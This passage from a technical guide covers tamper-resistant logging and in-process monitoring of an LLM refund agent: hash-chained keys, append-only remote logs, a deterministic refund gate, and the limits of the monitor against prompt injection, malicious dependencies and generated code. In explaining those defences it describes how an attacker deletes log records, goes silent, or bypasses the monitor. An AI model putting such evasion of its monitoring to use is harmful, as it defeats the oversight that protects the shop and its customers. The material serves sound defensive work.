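The handler can protect older log records by changing the key after each record. It uses key *k*ᵢ to calculate an authentication code for record *i*, derives the next key as *k*ᵢ₊₁ = *H*(*k*ᵢ), and deletes the old key. An auditor keeps the first key, *k*₀, on another machine and can derive all the others to check the codes.

If an attacker takes over just before the handler writes record 100, the process holds *k*₁₀₀ but no earlier key. The hash function can't be reversed, so the attacker can't forge records 0 to 99. They can delete records 90 to 99 but can't write replacements, so a new record 100 would reveal the gap. If they also stopped writing new records, it would look as if the agent were idle. A routine record every minute would help the auditor notice. The method also depends on erasing the old keys, which is hard to guarantee in Python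 because copies may remain in memory.

Sending each record to another machine immediately is simpler and often more useful, as long as that machine lets the handler add records but not change or delete them. If the handler sends the record from `on_tool_start` and waits for confirmation, the shop has a copy before the refund goes out, and an attacker who takes over later can't remove it. None of these methods helps if the attacker already controls the process, since the handler may never send the record.

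### What to trust an in-process monitor with

An in-process monitor is a good choice for catching honest mistakes. Protection from tampering matters little here, because a developer who forgets to register a handler isn't trying to hide it. Because the monitor runs close to the agent, it receives the order and the refund amount in readable form, and it can catch a developer's misplaced decimal point before the refund goes out.

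In a prompt injection attack, the attacker controls only text. A deterministic gate in the agent's process can reliably hold refunds above $200 if the agent has a fixed set of reviewed tools and every refund passes through the gate. This protection also depends on the framework handling the attacker's text only as data, which is why the deserialisation flaws matter.

A malicious tool or dependency is different, because its code can change or bypass the monitor. A callback record may still help an investigator if the attacker didn't alter it, and a clumsy attack may well trigger an alert. But an empty log isn't evidence that nothing happened. The payment key has to be kept outside the process, and Microsoft's maintainers recommend running their own in-process toolkit inside containers for much the same reason.

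If the agent writes code, whether the monitor can be trusted depends on where that code runs. If `run_python` runs it in the agent's process, the shop shouldn't rely on the handler to contain it, because generated code can break the monitor even by accident. If the code runs in a container without credentials, it can't reach the handler, which can keep checking `issue_refund`. The handler can also record the source code before it runs, but the container's own limits have to control what the code does.
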